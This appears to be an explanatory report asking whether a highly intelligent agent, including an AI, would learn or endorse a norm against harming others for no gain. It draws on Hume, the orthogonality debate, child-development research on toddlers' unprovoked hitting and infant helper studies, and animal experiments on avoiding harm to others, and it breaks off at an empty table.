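# Would a highly intelligent agent learn or endorse a norm against harming others for no gain?

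## What harming others for no gain means, and what it is to learn or endorse a norm against it

Most people believe it is wrong to hurt someone for no reason. Philosophers have disagreed for centuries over whether this belief is particular to human beings or whether any sufficiently intelligent being would come to share it, and people who forecast the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have since taken up the dispute. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a simple example of harm for no gain in section 5 of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where he asks whether a man out walking would "tread as willingly on another's gouty toes" as on the hard pavement. Gout makes the joints, often those of the foot, acutely painful. The walker has no quarrel with the sufferer and gains nothing by stepping on his toes instead of the pavement, so the sufferer's pain is the only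 basis for choosing between them.

Hume thought it plain that a walker would step on the pavement rather than on a stranger's gouty toes, and that even a thoroughly selfish man would do the same. He expects the selfish man only to show a "cool preference" for the stranger's comfort when his own interests are not involved, not to give anything up for him. Shortly after, Hume makes a related claim about cruelty: "Absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice has never, perhaps, place in any human breast." He suggests that even the emperor Nero's cruelty may have come from constant fear and resentment.

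Both claims are about people. Hume writes of anyone "who wears a human heart", but he also imagines a perfectly malicious creature which, if nature contained one, would take pleasure in misery and be pained by whatever did mankind good. In the opening section of the *Enquiry*, he asks whether moral opinions ought to be the same for every rational being, as judgments of truth are, or whether they depend on how the human species happens to be made, as the perception of beauty does. He thought that reasoning does much to prepare a moral judgment, but that the final judgment comes from a feeling common to the species. Hume had already drawn the consequence, with some regret, in a letter to the philosopher Francis Hutcheson of March 16, 1740. If morality rests on sentiment, he wrote, "it regards only human Nature & human Life". He argued that reason would be the same in all rational beings, but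 that only experience could show that their sentiments are the same, and nobody has any experience of beings superior to us.

### Harm that brings no gain

Gratuitous harm is harm to another that advances none of the agent's aims, except possibly a wish for the harm itself. It can be indifferent or malicious. Harm is indifferent when the agent gives the victim no weight but does not want him to suffer, as when a walker treads on someone's gouty toes because he does not care whether he steps on toes or pavement. If the walker crosses the road to tread on them because he wants or enjoys the suffering, the harm is malicious.

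A simplified formula shows how the kinds are related. Suppose an agent scores an act as *g* − *wh*, where *g* is what the agent gains from the act apart from any feeling about the victim, *h* is the size of the harm, and *w* is the weight the agent gives to the victim's welfare. In Hume's case *g* is zero. If *w* is even slightly positive, the score is negative and the walker avoids the toes. If *w* is zero, the score is zero and chance decides whether he treads on toes or pavement. If *w* is negative, the harm itself attracts him, and if the attraction is strong enough he will do harm even at a loss to himself, which economists and biologists call spite.

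The formula also shows that even a tiny *w* is enough to satisfy the norm against gratuitous harm. An agent whose *w* was one in a billion would never tread on a stranger's toes for nothing, but would do it for a penny. Harm for a small gain is therefore a separate matter. It may be just as wrong, and the person who does it may be hardly less callous than the indifferent walker, but it advances an aim. An argument that intelligent beings would avoid gratuitous harm does not show that they would give up a small gain to avoid harming someone.

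Harm as a side effect needs separate treatment too. Suppose a driver who is late for work goes through a puddle and soaks a pedestrian. He gains nothing from the soaking, but he does gain from the speed, and he could not avoid soaking the pedestrian without slowing down. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) describes the fear that a very capable machine might destroy humanity, either by design or as a side effect of pursuing something else. A harmful side effect counts as gratuitous only if the agent could have avoided it without giving anything up and did not bother. If the road is empty and the driver could steer round the puddle without losing a second, soaking the pedestrian is indifferent harm.

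The phrase "no gain" is ambiguous when a sadist enjoys his victim's pain, because enjoyment is a kind of gain. But if that enjoyment counted, torture for fun would not be gratuitous and only absent-minded harms would be, which is absurd. In this report, satisfying a desire for the harm itself therefore does not count as a gain, so the sadist's act is gratuitous. Other rewards do count, such as the information a torturer wants or the impression a bully hopes to make on onlookers. Revenge is harder to classify, because the avenger wants the suffering but wants it as repayment. Hume excluded revenge from his example by specifying that the walker has no quarrel with the sufferer, and the clear cases of gratuitous harm are also unprovoked.

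### Learning, endorsing and complying

An agent has learned a norm if it can state the norm, apply it to new cases and predict how others will judge those cases. It endorses the norm if it treats the norm as a reason for how it acts, whether or not anyone enforces it. It complies if it acts as the norm requires, for whatever reason.

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, the psychologists Myers and Everett (2026) break down a decent person's attitude to kicking a dog. Such a person understands that a hard kick will hurt, predicts that the dog would rather not be kicked, and knows that most people condemn kicking dogs, all of which is learning. The person also has a motive to keep dogs from harm, which is part of endorsement. Imagining the kick from the dog's side and feeling for the dog fall somewhere between learning and endorsement.

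Learning a norm, endorsing it and complying with it can each occur without the others. Myers and Everett note that some people with psychopathy are highly intelligent and understand moral norms quite well but do not feel moved to follow them. Such a person who hurts others for no gain has learned the norm but neither endorses nor complies with it. A chess program complies without having learned or endorsed the norm, since it has never hurt anyone for no gain. Endorsement on its own is the least clear case, because nobody can treat a rule as a reason without some grasp of what it requires. A small boy might stop hitting his sister because she is crying, yet still hurt the cat by pulling its tail for no purpose. He has the concern but lacks most of the competence, since he cannot put the rule into words or apply it to cats.

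Mixed cases are more common, and the best known in philosophy is Hume's "sensible knave", who appears honest but cheats when it is safe. Millican, in *Hume*, observes that Hume has no argument certain to move such a person. The knave has learned the norms and mostly complies with them, without endorsing any. Because he cheats only for profit, he may well follow the norm against harming others for no gain more faithfully than the norm against theft. Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an agent endorses this norm, since any agent who expects even a little trouble from hurting people has a motive to avoid it when there is nothing to gain.

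### Two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon distinguish two uses of "intelligent", and what one should expect of an intelligent being depends on which is meant. One is instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word roughly this way, to mean the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or working out which means best serve the goals one already has. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reviewed more than seventy definitions and reached a similar one, the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of environment. Classical decision theory formalizes the idea. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the highest total.

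An agent's values ultimately rest on its final goals, which Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, explains as the things someone wants for their own sake. People usually want money, by contrast, for what it buys. If a walker's final goals give no value to a stranger's comfort, either directly or through its consequences, then better calculation won't make the walker prefer stepping on the pavement to stepping on the stranger's toes.

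Müller and Cannon use "general intelligence" in a wider sense that includes the ability to judge goals. They think a person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reflect on that goal and give it up, and they would expect a generally intelligent machine to do the same. They argue that anyone who doubts this must suppose that intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, can but would not, would never revise them, or would revise them and then fail to act. Human beings do sometimes reflect, revise and act, but they already have sympathy, shame and many other wants when they reconsider a goal. The sand-counter who quits presumably has some of these to draw on. The human example therefore cannot settle what reflection would do in a mind without them.

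If "intelligent" is meant in the wide sense, which includes recognising moral reasons and acting on them, then intelligent beings endorse the norm by definition. The more interesting question is then whether a being that is brilliant at science, planning and persuasion must also be intelligent in this sense.

### How strong the claim is

The claim that intelligent agents would share the norm can apply to every possible intelligent agent, to most of those likely to arise, or only to those that grow up among others like themselves.

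If the claim is about every possible agent, a single coherent counterexample refutes it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts this version, because it holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be. The thesis doesn't contradict weaker versions. As Myers and Everett point out, it is compatible with intelligence and good values usually occurring together. Writers on both sides overlook this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses those who warn about AI of moving from "an unfriendly superintelligence is possible" to "one is likely", and sometimes to "one is certain". People can also make the opposite mistake, concluding that intelligence itself brings decency because the clever people they know are decent.

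Whether most of the agents likely to arise would share the norm depends on how they originate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the complete separation of intelligence from values biologically unrealistic. Organisms learn what they need to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. For example, pain warns of injury, and a bitter taste warns of poison. This is a fair objection to the idea that a mind could be given any goal, but it supports the norm much less, because these values concern the organism's own welfare, and an organism could have many of them without caring about harm to others. Present-day AI systems provide another kind of evidence. The more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate and expensive safety training, and report that capable models without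 such training do not show the same agreement.

Hume begins to explain how agents that grow up among others like themselves could learn such a norm. He writes that interests differ from person to person, so people who want to discuss conduct need words that do not depend on whose interest is at stake. Conversation pushes them towards a common standard, by which even the most selfish must call beneficial conduct good and harmful conduct bad. But Hume adds that people's feelings do not wholly follow this standard, which is enough "at least, for discourse". Social life therefore guarantees a good deal of learning, but how much endorsement it produces is less certain.

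### Who holds it

The boldest version has respected precursors in philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, the English philosopher Samuel Clarke, writing in 1706, thought it as irrational to deny that killing an innocent person is wrong as to deny that three times three is nine. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, and Kant grounded moral agency in rationality. More recently, Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau have held that moral reasons motivate any rational agent who is aware of them. Some writers on AI have reached similar conclusions through different arguments, including the researcher Andrew Critch, who starts from how agents deal with one another.

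These arguments rely heavily on two philosophical doctrines. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, which would give an intelligent being something to discover. Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act wrong necessarily brings some motivation not to do it. If realism is true and internalism is false, a being could know that it should not harm others for no gain and still not care. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists the assumption that a machine that knows about morality will base its decisions on it among those behind the hope that smarter machines will be more moral. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) adds that realism does not guarantee that an intelligent being would discover moral truths, because they might exist and be out of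 reach.

Other versions are less guarded. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes, and rejects, a prediction that a massive superintelligence "will naturally be compassionate". *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes the extrapolation that, since people became less violent and more inclusive as their cultures advanced, a far more advanced mind should be kinder still. According to Dung, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. The observation is suggestive, but many of the scientists who left Germany, including Einstein, were themselves targets of the regime and did not need exceptional intelligence to see what was wrong with it.

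Ordinary people seem to make the same connection. In nine studies with about 3,900 participants, most of them British, Myers and Everett described either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI and asked what he or it would be like. In one study, they explicitly used the narrow sense of intelligence, telling the 353 participants to think only of how well the agent achieves whatever goals it has. Participants then rated the agent's moral competence (its grasp of norms and ability to foresee and explain right and wrong) and its moral motivation (its concern to avoid harm, to help and to be fair). They rated highly intelligent agents higher on both. The effect was much larger for competence, with a partial eta squared of 0.50, than for motivation, at 0.16. This statistic is the share of variation that the description accounted for, after excluding variation explained by the other factors.

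In a follow-up, 362 people rated an unintelligent agent, either an AI or a man, then read about a breakthrough that made it vastly more intelligent and rated it again. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about one standard deviation for the AI and about half a standard deviation for the man. Another 365 people, asked directly, also expected greater intelligence to bring greater moral motivation in both cases.

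These findings describe what people expect, based on short written descriptions, and cannot show whether those expectations are right. No question singled out harm that brings no gain. But the researchers noticed that people seem to picture an immoral man as cruel and an immoral machine as failing to understand what is right, which bears on the difference between malice and indifference. An agent that fully understands the pain but gives it no weight fits neither picture.

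## How children come to treat unprovoked harm as wrong

Around their third birthday, most children begin to judge that hitting people is wrong. A year and a half earlier, the same children will hit someone who has done nothing to them, and may look pleased about it. Psychologists disagree about what happens in between. Nativists such as Paul Bloom hold that an aversion to unprovoked harm is innate, because babies seem to have it before any experience could have taught it to them. Babies do hit people, but Bloom interprets this as retaliation. Constructivists such as Elliot Turiel and his former student Audun Dahl think children develop the norm through their interactions with other people. Dahl (2014) points out in *Mothers' orientations to infants' moral, prudential, and pragmatic transgressions* that if children acquire the aversion, there must be a time when they hurt others without provocation,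 and observers can check whether there is.

### Toddlers who hit without provocation

Dahl looked for such a time in two studies of infants aged 11 to 24 months, published in 2016 as *Infants’ unprovoked acts of force toward others*. In *Theoretical Implications of a Joint Look at Early Prosocial and Aggressive Tendencies*, Dahl and Martinez define an act of force as an abrupt use of force on another person's body, directly or with an object. The act is unprovoked if nothing has blocked the infant's goals beforehand. For example, the mother of an 18-month-old girl told researchers that when her daughter got excited in play, she would "give us a big whack in our face". A boy who bites his brother for taking his toy has been provoked, so his bite would not count.

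In the first study, Dahl asked 74 mothers, whose infants were 16 months old on average, to describe a recent time when their child had hurt someone. *Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked* (Jarrett, 2015) reports that 76% of the acts were unprovoked and came without visible distress. The shares Jarrett gives for unprovoked, provoked and accidental acts add up to 105%, so the figure should be read as about three-quarters. Mothers also chose which incidents to describe, and they may remember an unprovoked bite more readily than a scuffle over a toy.

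The second study avoids that problem. Dahl filmed 26 other infants at home, with their mother and an older sibling, for two and a half hours at 14 months and in most cases again at 19 and 24 months. This time 49% of the acts of force were unprovoked, 43% were provoked and 8% were accidents. Every child filmed at all three ages hurt someone on purpose at least once, and Dahl reports that 82% of them did so without provocation or any sign of distress.

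The two kinds of force also changed differently with age. Provoked force rose throughout the second year. Unprovoked force peaked at around 18 months, rising from 0.85 acts an hour at 14 months to 1.42 at 19 months, then falling slightly to 1.27 at 24 months. This suggests that toddlers don't hit people only because they cannot yet control their frustration. A large part of their hitting involves no frustration, and that part begins to decline while the rest is still increasing.

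Most of the unprovoked acts looked to Dahl like exploration or attempts to get attention. Some were clumsy, as when a child who probably meant to stroke the dog hit it over the head. Infants whose parents described them as especially prone to pleasure committed more unprovoked acts, which also suggests play more than rage. Dahl avoids the word "aggression" because it implies an intent to harm, which he calls "difficult or impossible to assess in infants".

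Many of these acts come close to indifferent harm. Suppose a toddler slaps her father's face to make him look at her, when a pat would have worked just as well. She is like the driver who could have steered round the puddle without losing any time. Malice is harder to find. In earlier research, mothers reported that their toddlers mostly showed pleasure when they upset other people, but a child can enjoy causing a commotion without knowing that the other person is in pain.

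Physical aggression as a whole, provoked and unprovoked, usually peaks at about two to three years and then falls steeply, according to earlier work reviewed in *Modeling trajectories of physical aggression from infancy to pre-school age* (Nærde, Janson and Stoolmiller, 2024). The study itself followed 1,159 Norwegian children and counted kicks and blows as aggression whatever the child intended. A small minority of children stay highly aggressive into middle childhood. The overall peak comes later than the peak for unprovoked force, presumably because children still hit over toys or when they don't get their way after they have begun to give up hitting for fun.

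Toddlers are sometimes violent, but not constantly. Parents in Quebec reported that 15% of 17-month-olds hit people but fewer than 1% did so often, according to *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* (2021), by Dale Hay and colleagues. When researchers watched toddlers play together, half of the children hit or pushed another child at least once.

Helping increases over the same months. Dahl and Martinez note that in the second year, children who help more hit about as much as other children, or more. Helpful children reliably hit less only when they are older. The likely explanation is that neither behaviour has much to do with anyone's welfare yet, and that a one-year-old hands someone a dropped clothes peg, or hits them, because other people are interesting.

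### Whether babies judge the harm that others do

A baby could disapprove of harm long before she can stop herself from hurting others, so her own behavior is not enough to show how she judges other people's. *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, reports the experiment that nativists have relied on most. Babies watched a climber try and fail to get up a hill. Sometimes a helper pushed it up, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it down. An experimenter then offered the baby both characters and noted which one she reached for. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. Babies also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer, so they seemed to dislike the hinderer as well as like the helper.

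The first serious challenge came from *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, which proposed that the babies were attracted to whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing, a conspicuous part of the helping scene. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, answered with experiments that tested the bouncing against a social cue, and concluded that the babies' preference depended on whether the climber looked towards the place it was trying to reach. Buon, Jacob and colleagues (2014), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested harm more directly. They showed infants of 10 and 29 months one agent who comforted a person and harmed an object, and another who did the reverse with the same bodily movements. Both age groups preferred the agent who comforted the person.

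Other laboratories then had trouble reproducing Hamlin's result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animations from Hamlin's group, sent her films of their pilot sessions and began the main test only after she had approved the procedure. Sixteen of their 32 infants chose the helper. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, had already tried twice to repeat a related study, in which 75% of nine-month-olds picked the puppet that helped another open a box. They found no preference either time. Schlingloff and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which found an overall preference for helpers but larger effects in work by Hamlin and her collaborators than in work by independent groups.

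The largest attempt was by ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same infant experiment in many laboratories. For *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and could include 567 of them in the analysis. In the social version, 49.34% of infants preferred the helper. In a control version, where the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85% preferred the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

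The percentages imply that about 300 infants were in the social version, so the margin of error is between five and six points either way. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of 54%, but not with one near the original 26 out of 28 (93%).

In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed 24 infants of about 11 months a puppet show over a video call. In the show, a bear drops its ball, and one rabbit gives it back while another runs off with it. The infants then saw both rabbits side by side for 30 seconds. They looked at the helpful rabbit for 10.1 seconds on average and at the other for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helpful one.

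The preference was fragile, however. In a second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. By the simplest count, 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful rabbit, which is close to chance, although an analysis of the raw looking times still found a modest preference. When the odd act came first, the count was 35 of 69 and no analysis found a preference. The family members babies see at home are rarely more consistent than that rabbit.

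The success at 11 months and the failure in 37 laboratories can both be genuine. Woo and colleagues tested older infants, showed them a dropped ball instead of a hill, and measured looking instead of reaching. Their infants were at home, whereas the ManyBabies infants had to reach towards a stranger shortly after the COVID-19 lockdowns, when they may have been unusually wary of new people. Any of these differences might explain the gap, and nobody has yet varied them one at a time. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a decade of ManyBabies projects that infant methods have limits which larger samples alone cannot remove.

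In *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents* (Vaporova and Zmyj, 2020), children of 9 months, 14 months and 4 years watched the box story, and none of the three groups preferred the helpful puppet. Four-year-olds usually know that hurting people is wrong, so a baby's failure to prefer the helper is weak evidence that she makes no moral evaluations.

So the hill experiment can no longer support the claim that six-month-olds have an innate moral sense, though the later failures do not refute it either. Even a strong preference for helpers would not amount to a norm against gratuitous harm. A baby who wants useful company has reason to prefer a helper whether or not she thinks the hinderer did wrong. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) explores another possibility, that she might be working out who is close to whom.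 The preference also concerns how other people behave, and it does not keep the same child from hitting her father for fun months later.

### How parents respond to harm

Toddlers hurt people before they understand many words, so parents have to convey the prohibition largely by other means. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, analysed the home visits to see how they do it. He compared mothers' responses when the child hurt someone, did something dangerous to himself (such as climbing on the couch) or merely caused inconvenience (such as spilling food). Mothers intervened 1,861 times, about ten times an hour. Only 120 of these episodes were about harm to others, but mothers handled them differently from the rest.

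| Response | Hurting someone | Danger to self | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical restraint, as a share of interventions | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| Direct orders, as a share of commands | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother softened her response when the child was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| Mother compromised or gave in | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Child obeyed at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

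A mother who stops her son from playing with her phone will often comfort him or offer him something else. If he bites his sister, she tells him to stop and rarely gives in, even if he cries. Dahl's coders rated the dangerous acts as potentially more serious than the harmful ones, so worse injuries do not explain the difference. In other research that Dahl describes, mothers were most likely to use a stern voice when a child harmed others and a frightened one when a child was in danger. They often responded to inconvenience in a loving or playful tone.

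Dahl gives several reasons for this firmness. One is that a child who falls off the couch learns from the pain, but a child who hits his sister feels none and has to learn that hitting is bad from how other people react. The 120 episodes took place over about 180 hours of observation. At that rate, a toddler who is awake for twelve hours a day would meet his mother's disapproval for hurting someone about eight times a day. The figure is probably lower for children without an older sibling, because every family in the study had one at home and siblings were the most frequent victims. Even so, it is hard to argue that children have too little experience to learn the norm.

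Mothers also gave a reason in 41% of all episodes. When they gave one after a child had hurt someone, they mentioned the harm to the victim 63% of the time. They almost never cited harm to others in the other two kinds of episode. A child who hurts someone therefore hears a reason specific to that kind of misdeed, as well as a firmer "no".

Dahl's study cannot show that insistence produces the aversion, because he did not vary how insistent caregivers were or follow the children to see who became gentle. His families came from one metropolitan area in the western United States, and 77% of the caregivers had a college degree. Being insistent is also different from being harsh. Nærde and colleagues asked Norwegian mothers and fathers of one-year-olds how often they yelled at or slapped the child for misbehaving, and harsh treatment by either parent helped predict the later course of the child's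 aggression. Genes that parents and children share may account for some of that link, but a parent who slaps a child for slapping also gives the child an example of slapping.

### Rules that a teacher could change

A child who says that hitting is wrong may mean only that adults forbid it. Turiel described his method for finding out in *The Development of Social Knowledge* (1983). He distinguished moral rules, which concern welfare, justice and rights, from conventions, such as what to wear to school or how to address a teacher. Conventions help a group run smoothly, but the group could have chosen different ones.

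In a typical interview, the researcher describes a misdeed, such as one child hitting another or a boy coming to school in his pyjamas. The child then answers a series of questions:

- Is it all right to do that, and how bad is it?
- Would it be all right if the school had no rule against it?
- Would it be all right if the teacher said that it was?
- Would it be all right in another school or another country, where people do it differently?
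- Why is it wrong?

Children generally say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, or if everybody at the school wore them. They say that hitting would still be wrong because it hurts. Similarly, Donna Weston and Turiel found in 1980 that most of the children they studied, aged 5 to 11, thought a school could let pupils take their clothes off but should not let them hit each other. Larry Nucci and Turiel later asked religious Christian and Jewish children whether a command from God would make it right to steal, and most did not think it would.

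According to Dahl, children do not seem to distinguish moral from other misdeeds at all reliably until around age three. By three or four, they think the rule against harm applies everywhere and that people could not abolish it by agreement. Three-year-olds also step in or show distress when one person wrongs another, so they do more than recite the rule.

Children's answers in these interviews are good evidence that they have learned the norm, since they can state it, give the reason for it and apply it to a school they have never seen. The answers are also some evidence that children endorse the norm, because the interviewer asks them to imagine that nobody enforces it. But a child could give these answers without endorsing the norm, as could some adults with psychopathy.

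The best-known criticism of Turiel's distinction came from the philosophers Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich and their colleagues, in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). They argued that researchers had drawn conclusions about harm in general from a narrow range of schoolyard examples. In an online survey, they asked adults about other kinds of harm. In one scenario, a ship's officer whipped a sailor who had been drunk on duty. Far more people accepted the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago, when such punishment was common and legal, than if it happened on a modern American ship. In another, instructors physically abused military trainees to prepare them for capture, and people's verdicts depended heavily on whether the authorities had approved the practice. Many respondents thus treated a rule against harm as dependent on custom or authority, much as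 Turiel's children treat the rule about pyjamas.

This objection succeeds against the claim that people regard all harm as wrong regardless of time and authority. It is weaker against the norm against gratuitous harm, because none of these harms is gratuitous. The officer wants discipline, and the instructors want soldiers who can withstand interrogation. When an authority approves such a practice, people may infer that it serves its purpose and that nothing milder would, so the approval changes what they believe about the harm as well as the rule they apply to it. The schoolyard examples, where one child hits another for no stated reason, are much closer to harm for no gain. They are too narrow to support a general theory of harm, but that narrowness makes them better suited to this question.

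Stich and colleagues, led by the anthropologist Daniel Fessler, studied adults in seven societies, five of them small-scale, for *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015). The adults tended to judge wrongs less harshly if they had happened long ago or far away, or if an important local person had approved them. Judging a wrong less harshly is not the same as permitting it, but the finding suggests that children may answer Turiel's questions so firmly partly because the examples are clear-cut.

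### Harm to outsiders

Even if children in every school and country condemn unprovoked harm, their judgment might still depend a good deal on who the victim is. In *Psychological and sociomoral reasoning in infancy*, Baillargeon, Scott and colleagues (2015) illustrate how adults see the matter with a man sitting in an airport as a stranger walks past with two heavy suitcases. Few people would blame the man for not offering to carry one, though they might if the traveler were his friend. But people would think him a lout if he stuck out a leg and tripped the stranger. On this view, the duty to help is owed mostly to one's own group, while the duty not to harm others for no reason is owed to everyone.

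In *Naïve Theories of Social Groups* (2012), Marjorie Rhodes told children about two invented groups of people and asked whom a member of one group would harm. Even three- to five-year-olds expected the victim to come from the other group. But the children were only predicting what someone would do, and a child can expect bad behaviour without approving of it.

In *Social Categories as Markers of Intrinsic Interpersonal Obligations* (2013), Rhodes and Lisa Chalik therefore asked about right and wrong by combining Turiel's method with invented groups. They told 124 children aged three to nine about harm within and between groups, with and without a rule against it. The children thought it wrong to harm a member of one's own group whatever the rules were. Their objection to harming a member of the other group depended on there being a rule, so they treated such harm more like a breach of convention,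 such as wearing pyjamas to school.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that children naturally arrive at a general norm against gratuitous harm. They may instead arrive at a norm against harming members of one's own group, and extend it to outsiders only when there is an explicit rule. The result calls for some caution, because the groups were invented for the study and the children knew almost nothing about them except that they were different. A child may also assume that two groups who hurt each other have some quarrel, and so not regard the harm as unprovoked. But neither point easily explains the difference in how the children treated the rules.

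Children seem to apply the norm against harm more evenly to insiders and outsiders than they apply conventions. Marco Schmidt, Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello (2012) had three-year-olds watch puppets break rules. The children objected more to a breach of convention when the offender belonged to their own group, as though outsiders could not be expected to know the convention. They objected to moral offences about equally whichever group the offender belonged to.

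Hamlin, Wynn and two colleagues reported that the bias about victims is already present in infancy (*Not like me = bad*, 2013). They let infants of 9 and 14 months choose between two foods, then introduced a puppet that preferred the food the infant had turned down. Infants favoured a character who treated this puppet badly over one who treated it well. If this finding is right, a liking for seeing those who are different treated badly appears about as early as any liking for kindness. But the experiment used much the same method of choosing between puppets as the helper and hinderer studies, so doubts about those studies apply equally to this one.

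### What children learn the norm from

The evidence suggests that children acquire the norm, at least in the sense that they do not follow it from the start. Toddlers hurt people without provocation, do it less from the middle of the second year and condemn it by about three. This sequence does not prove that teaching is responsible. Children also start walking and go through puberty on a rough schedule without being taught, and an aversion to harm might mature in a similar way. Separating the effects of teaching and maturation would require raising some children among people who never reacted to being hurt, and nobody will run that experiment.

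To learn this norm, a child has to discover that other people feel pain and that her own blows cause it. Victims supply some of this information by crying out or hitting back, and Jarrett reports that unprovoked acts were especially likely to draw a bad reaction from parents and siblings. Parents also insist on the rule and explain that the blow hurt the victim. The child may learn some of the rest statistically, by inferring how widely a rule applies from the cases she has seen. The studies of invented groups suggest that she can infer this incorrectly.

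A child could have all this information and still not care. A toddler who slaps someone may not realise that it hurts, so that her estimate of *h* in the formula *g* − *wh* is too low, or she may know that it hurts but give the pain no weight, so that *w* is zero. Jarrett says unprovoked force may decline after 18 months because toddlers have learned that it hurts or because they have become more sensitive to other people's distress. Dahl's studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

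Some evidence suggests that *w* changes too. Dahl and Martinez describe how infants early in the second year rarely try to comfort a person in distress, but often do a year later. By then they also care that a person in need gets help, even if somebody else provides it. This suggests they want more than attention or praise, because a child who wanted only those would want to do the helping herself.

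Any capable learner could presumably correct a mistaken *h* by understanding the world better, but that understanding might not produce a positive *w*. Human toddlers have more than intelligence to help them learn not to hit. They enjoy other people's company, they depend on the people they hit, and most of them come to find another person's crying unpleasant. A learner without these traits could receive the same eight scoldings a day and learn only that hitting people leads to scoldings.

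## Whether other animals avoid harming each other

Charles Darwin argued in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with strong social instincts would, very probably, "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. Animals differ in how intelligent they are and how closely they live together, so they offer some evidence about which of the two matters more.

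In Darwin's account, social instincts make an animal enjoy company, feel some sympathy for its companions and do things for them, while intelligence lets it remember and compare. An animal that snatched food from a companion can recall doing so after its hunger has passed. Because it is still attached to the companion, it then regrets what it did. Language lets the group express its wishes, and habit strengthens all of these tendencies. The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin therefore took Darwin to find the true foundation of moral feeling in the social instincts. Darwin's claim does not cover a highly intelligent animal without those instincts. Such an animal would remember having hurt another, but Darwin gives no reason why the memory should trouble it.

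Darwin did not expect every social animal to arrive at human morality. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. He added that such a creature would still have some feeling of right and wrong. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe objected that this turned the brutality of bees into morality.

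However, the bees' killing serves a purpose. Worker bees get rid of the males when food runs short, because the males eat honey and do no work, and a queen kills other queens because they are her rivals. The example shows that intelligent social beings might approve of killing that serves the group, but not whether they would also condemn killing that serves nobody. More importantly for this question, Darwin thought that an animal's sympathy extends only to members of its own community, not to its whole species, so his theory directly predicts only a norm about how to treat companions.

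### Rats and monkeys that give up food

The psychologist Russell Church trained rats to press a lever for food and then exposed them to a neighbouring rat receiving electric shocks. According to Chen, Martínez and Cheng (2018), in *The Developmental Origins of the Social Brain*, rats held back from pressing when it came with shocks to a neighbour they could see. Church's own paper, *Emotional Reactions of Rats to the Pain of Others* (1959), reports that rats that had earlier been shocked at the same moments as another rat slowed down most, while those that had never been shocked slowed only a little and soon recovered. The drop in pressing is hard to interpret, because frightened rats freeze and so stop pressing whether or not they care about their neighbour.

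In *"Altruistic" Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys* (1964), Jules Masserman, Stanley Wechkin and William Terris taught 15 monkeys to pull one of two chains for food, depending on the colour of a light. They then rewired one chain so that pulling it also shocked another monkey. Ten of the 15 came to prefer the other chain, although it brought them half as much food. Of the remaining five, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve, going hungry rather than shocking the other monkey. Monkeys were more likely to avoid shocking the other monkey if they had felt shocks themselves or knew it. However, the paper is only two pages long, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow anyone to repeat the experiment today.

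A more recent experiment on rats has much better controls. Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, put a rat in a box with two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. One lever was twice as hard to press as the other. The researchers let the rat choose freely 20 times to see which lever it preferred, usually the easier one. For the next three days, pressing the preferred lever also gave a one-second shock to a second rat behind a perforated transparent wall. In most versions of the experiment, the first rat had received four shocks beforehand.

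| What the rat at the levers faced | Number of rats | Result |
|---|---|---|
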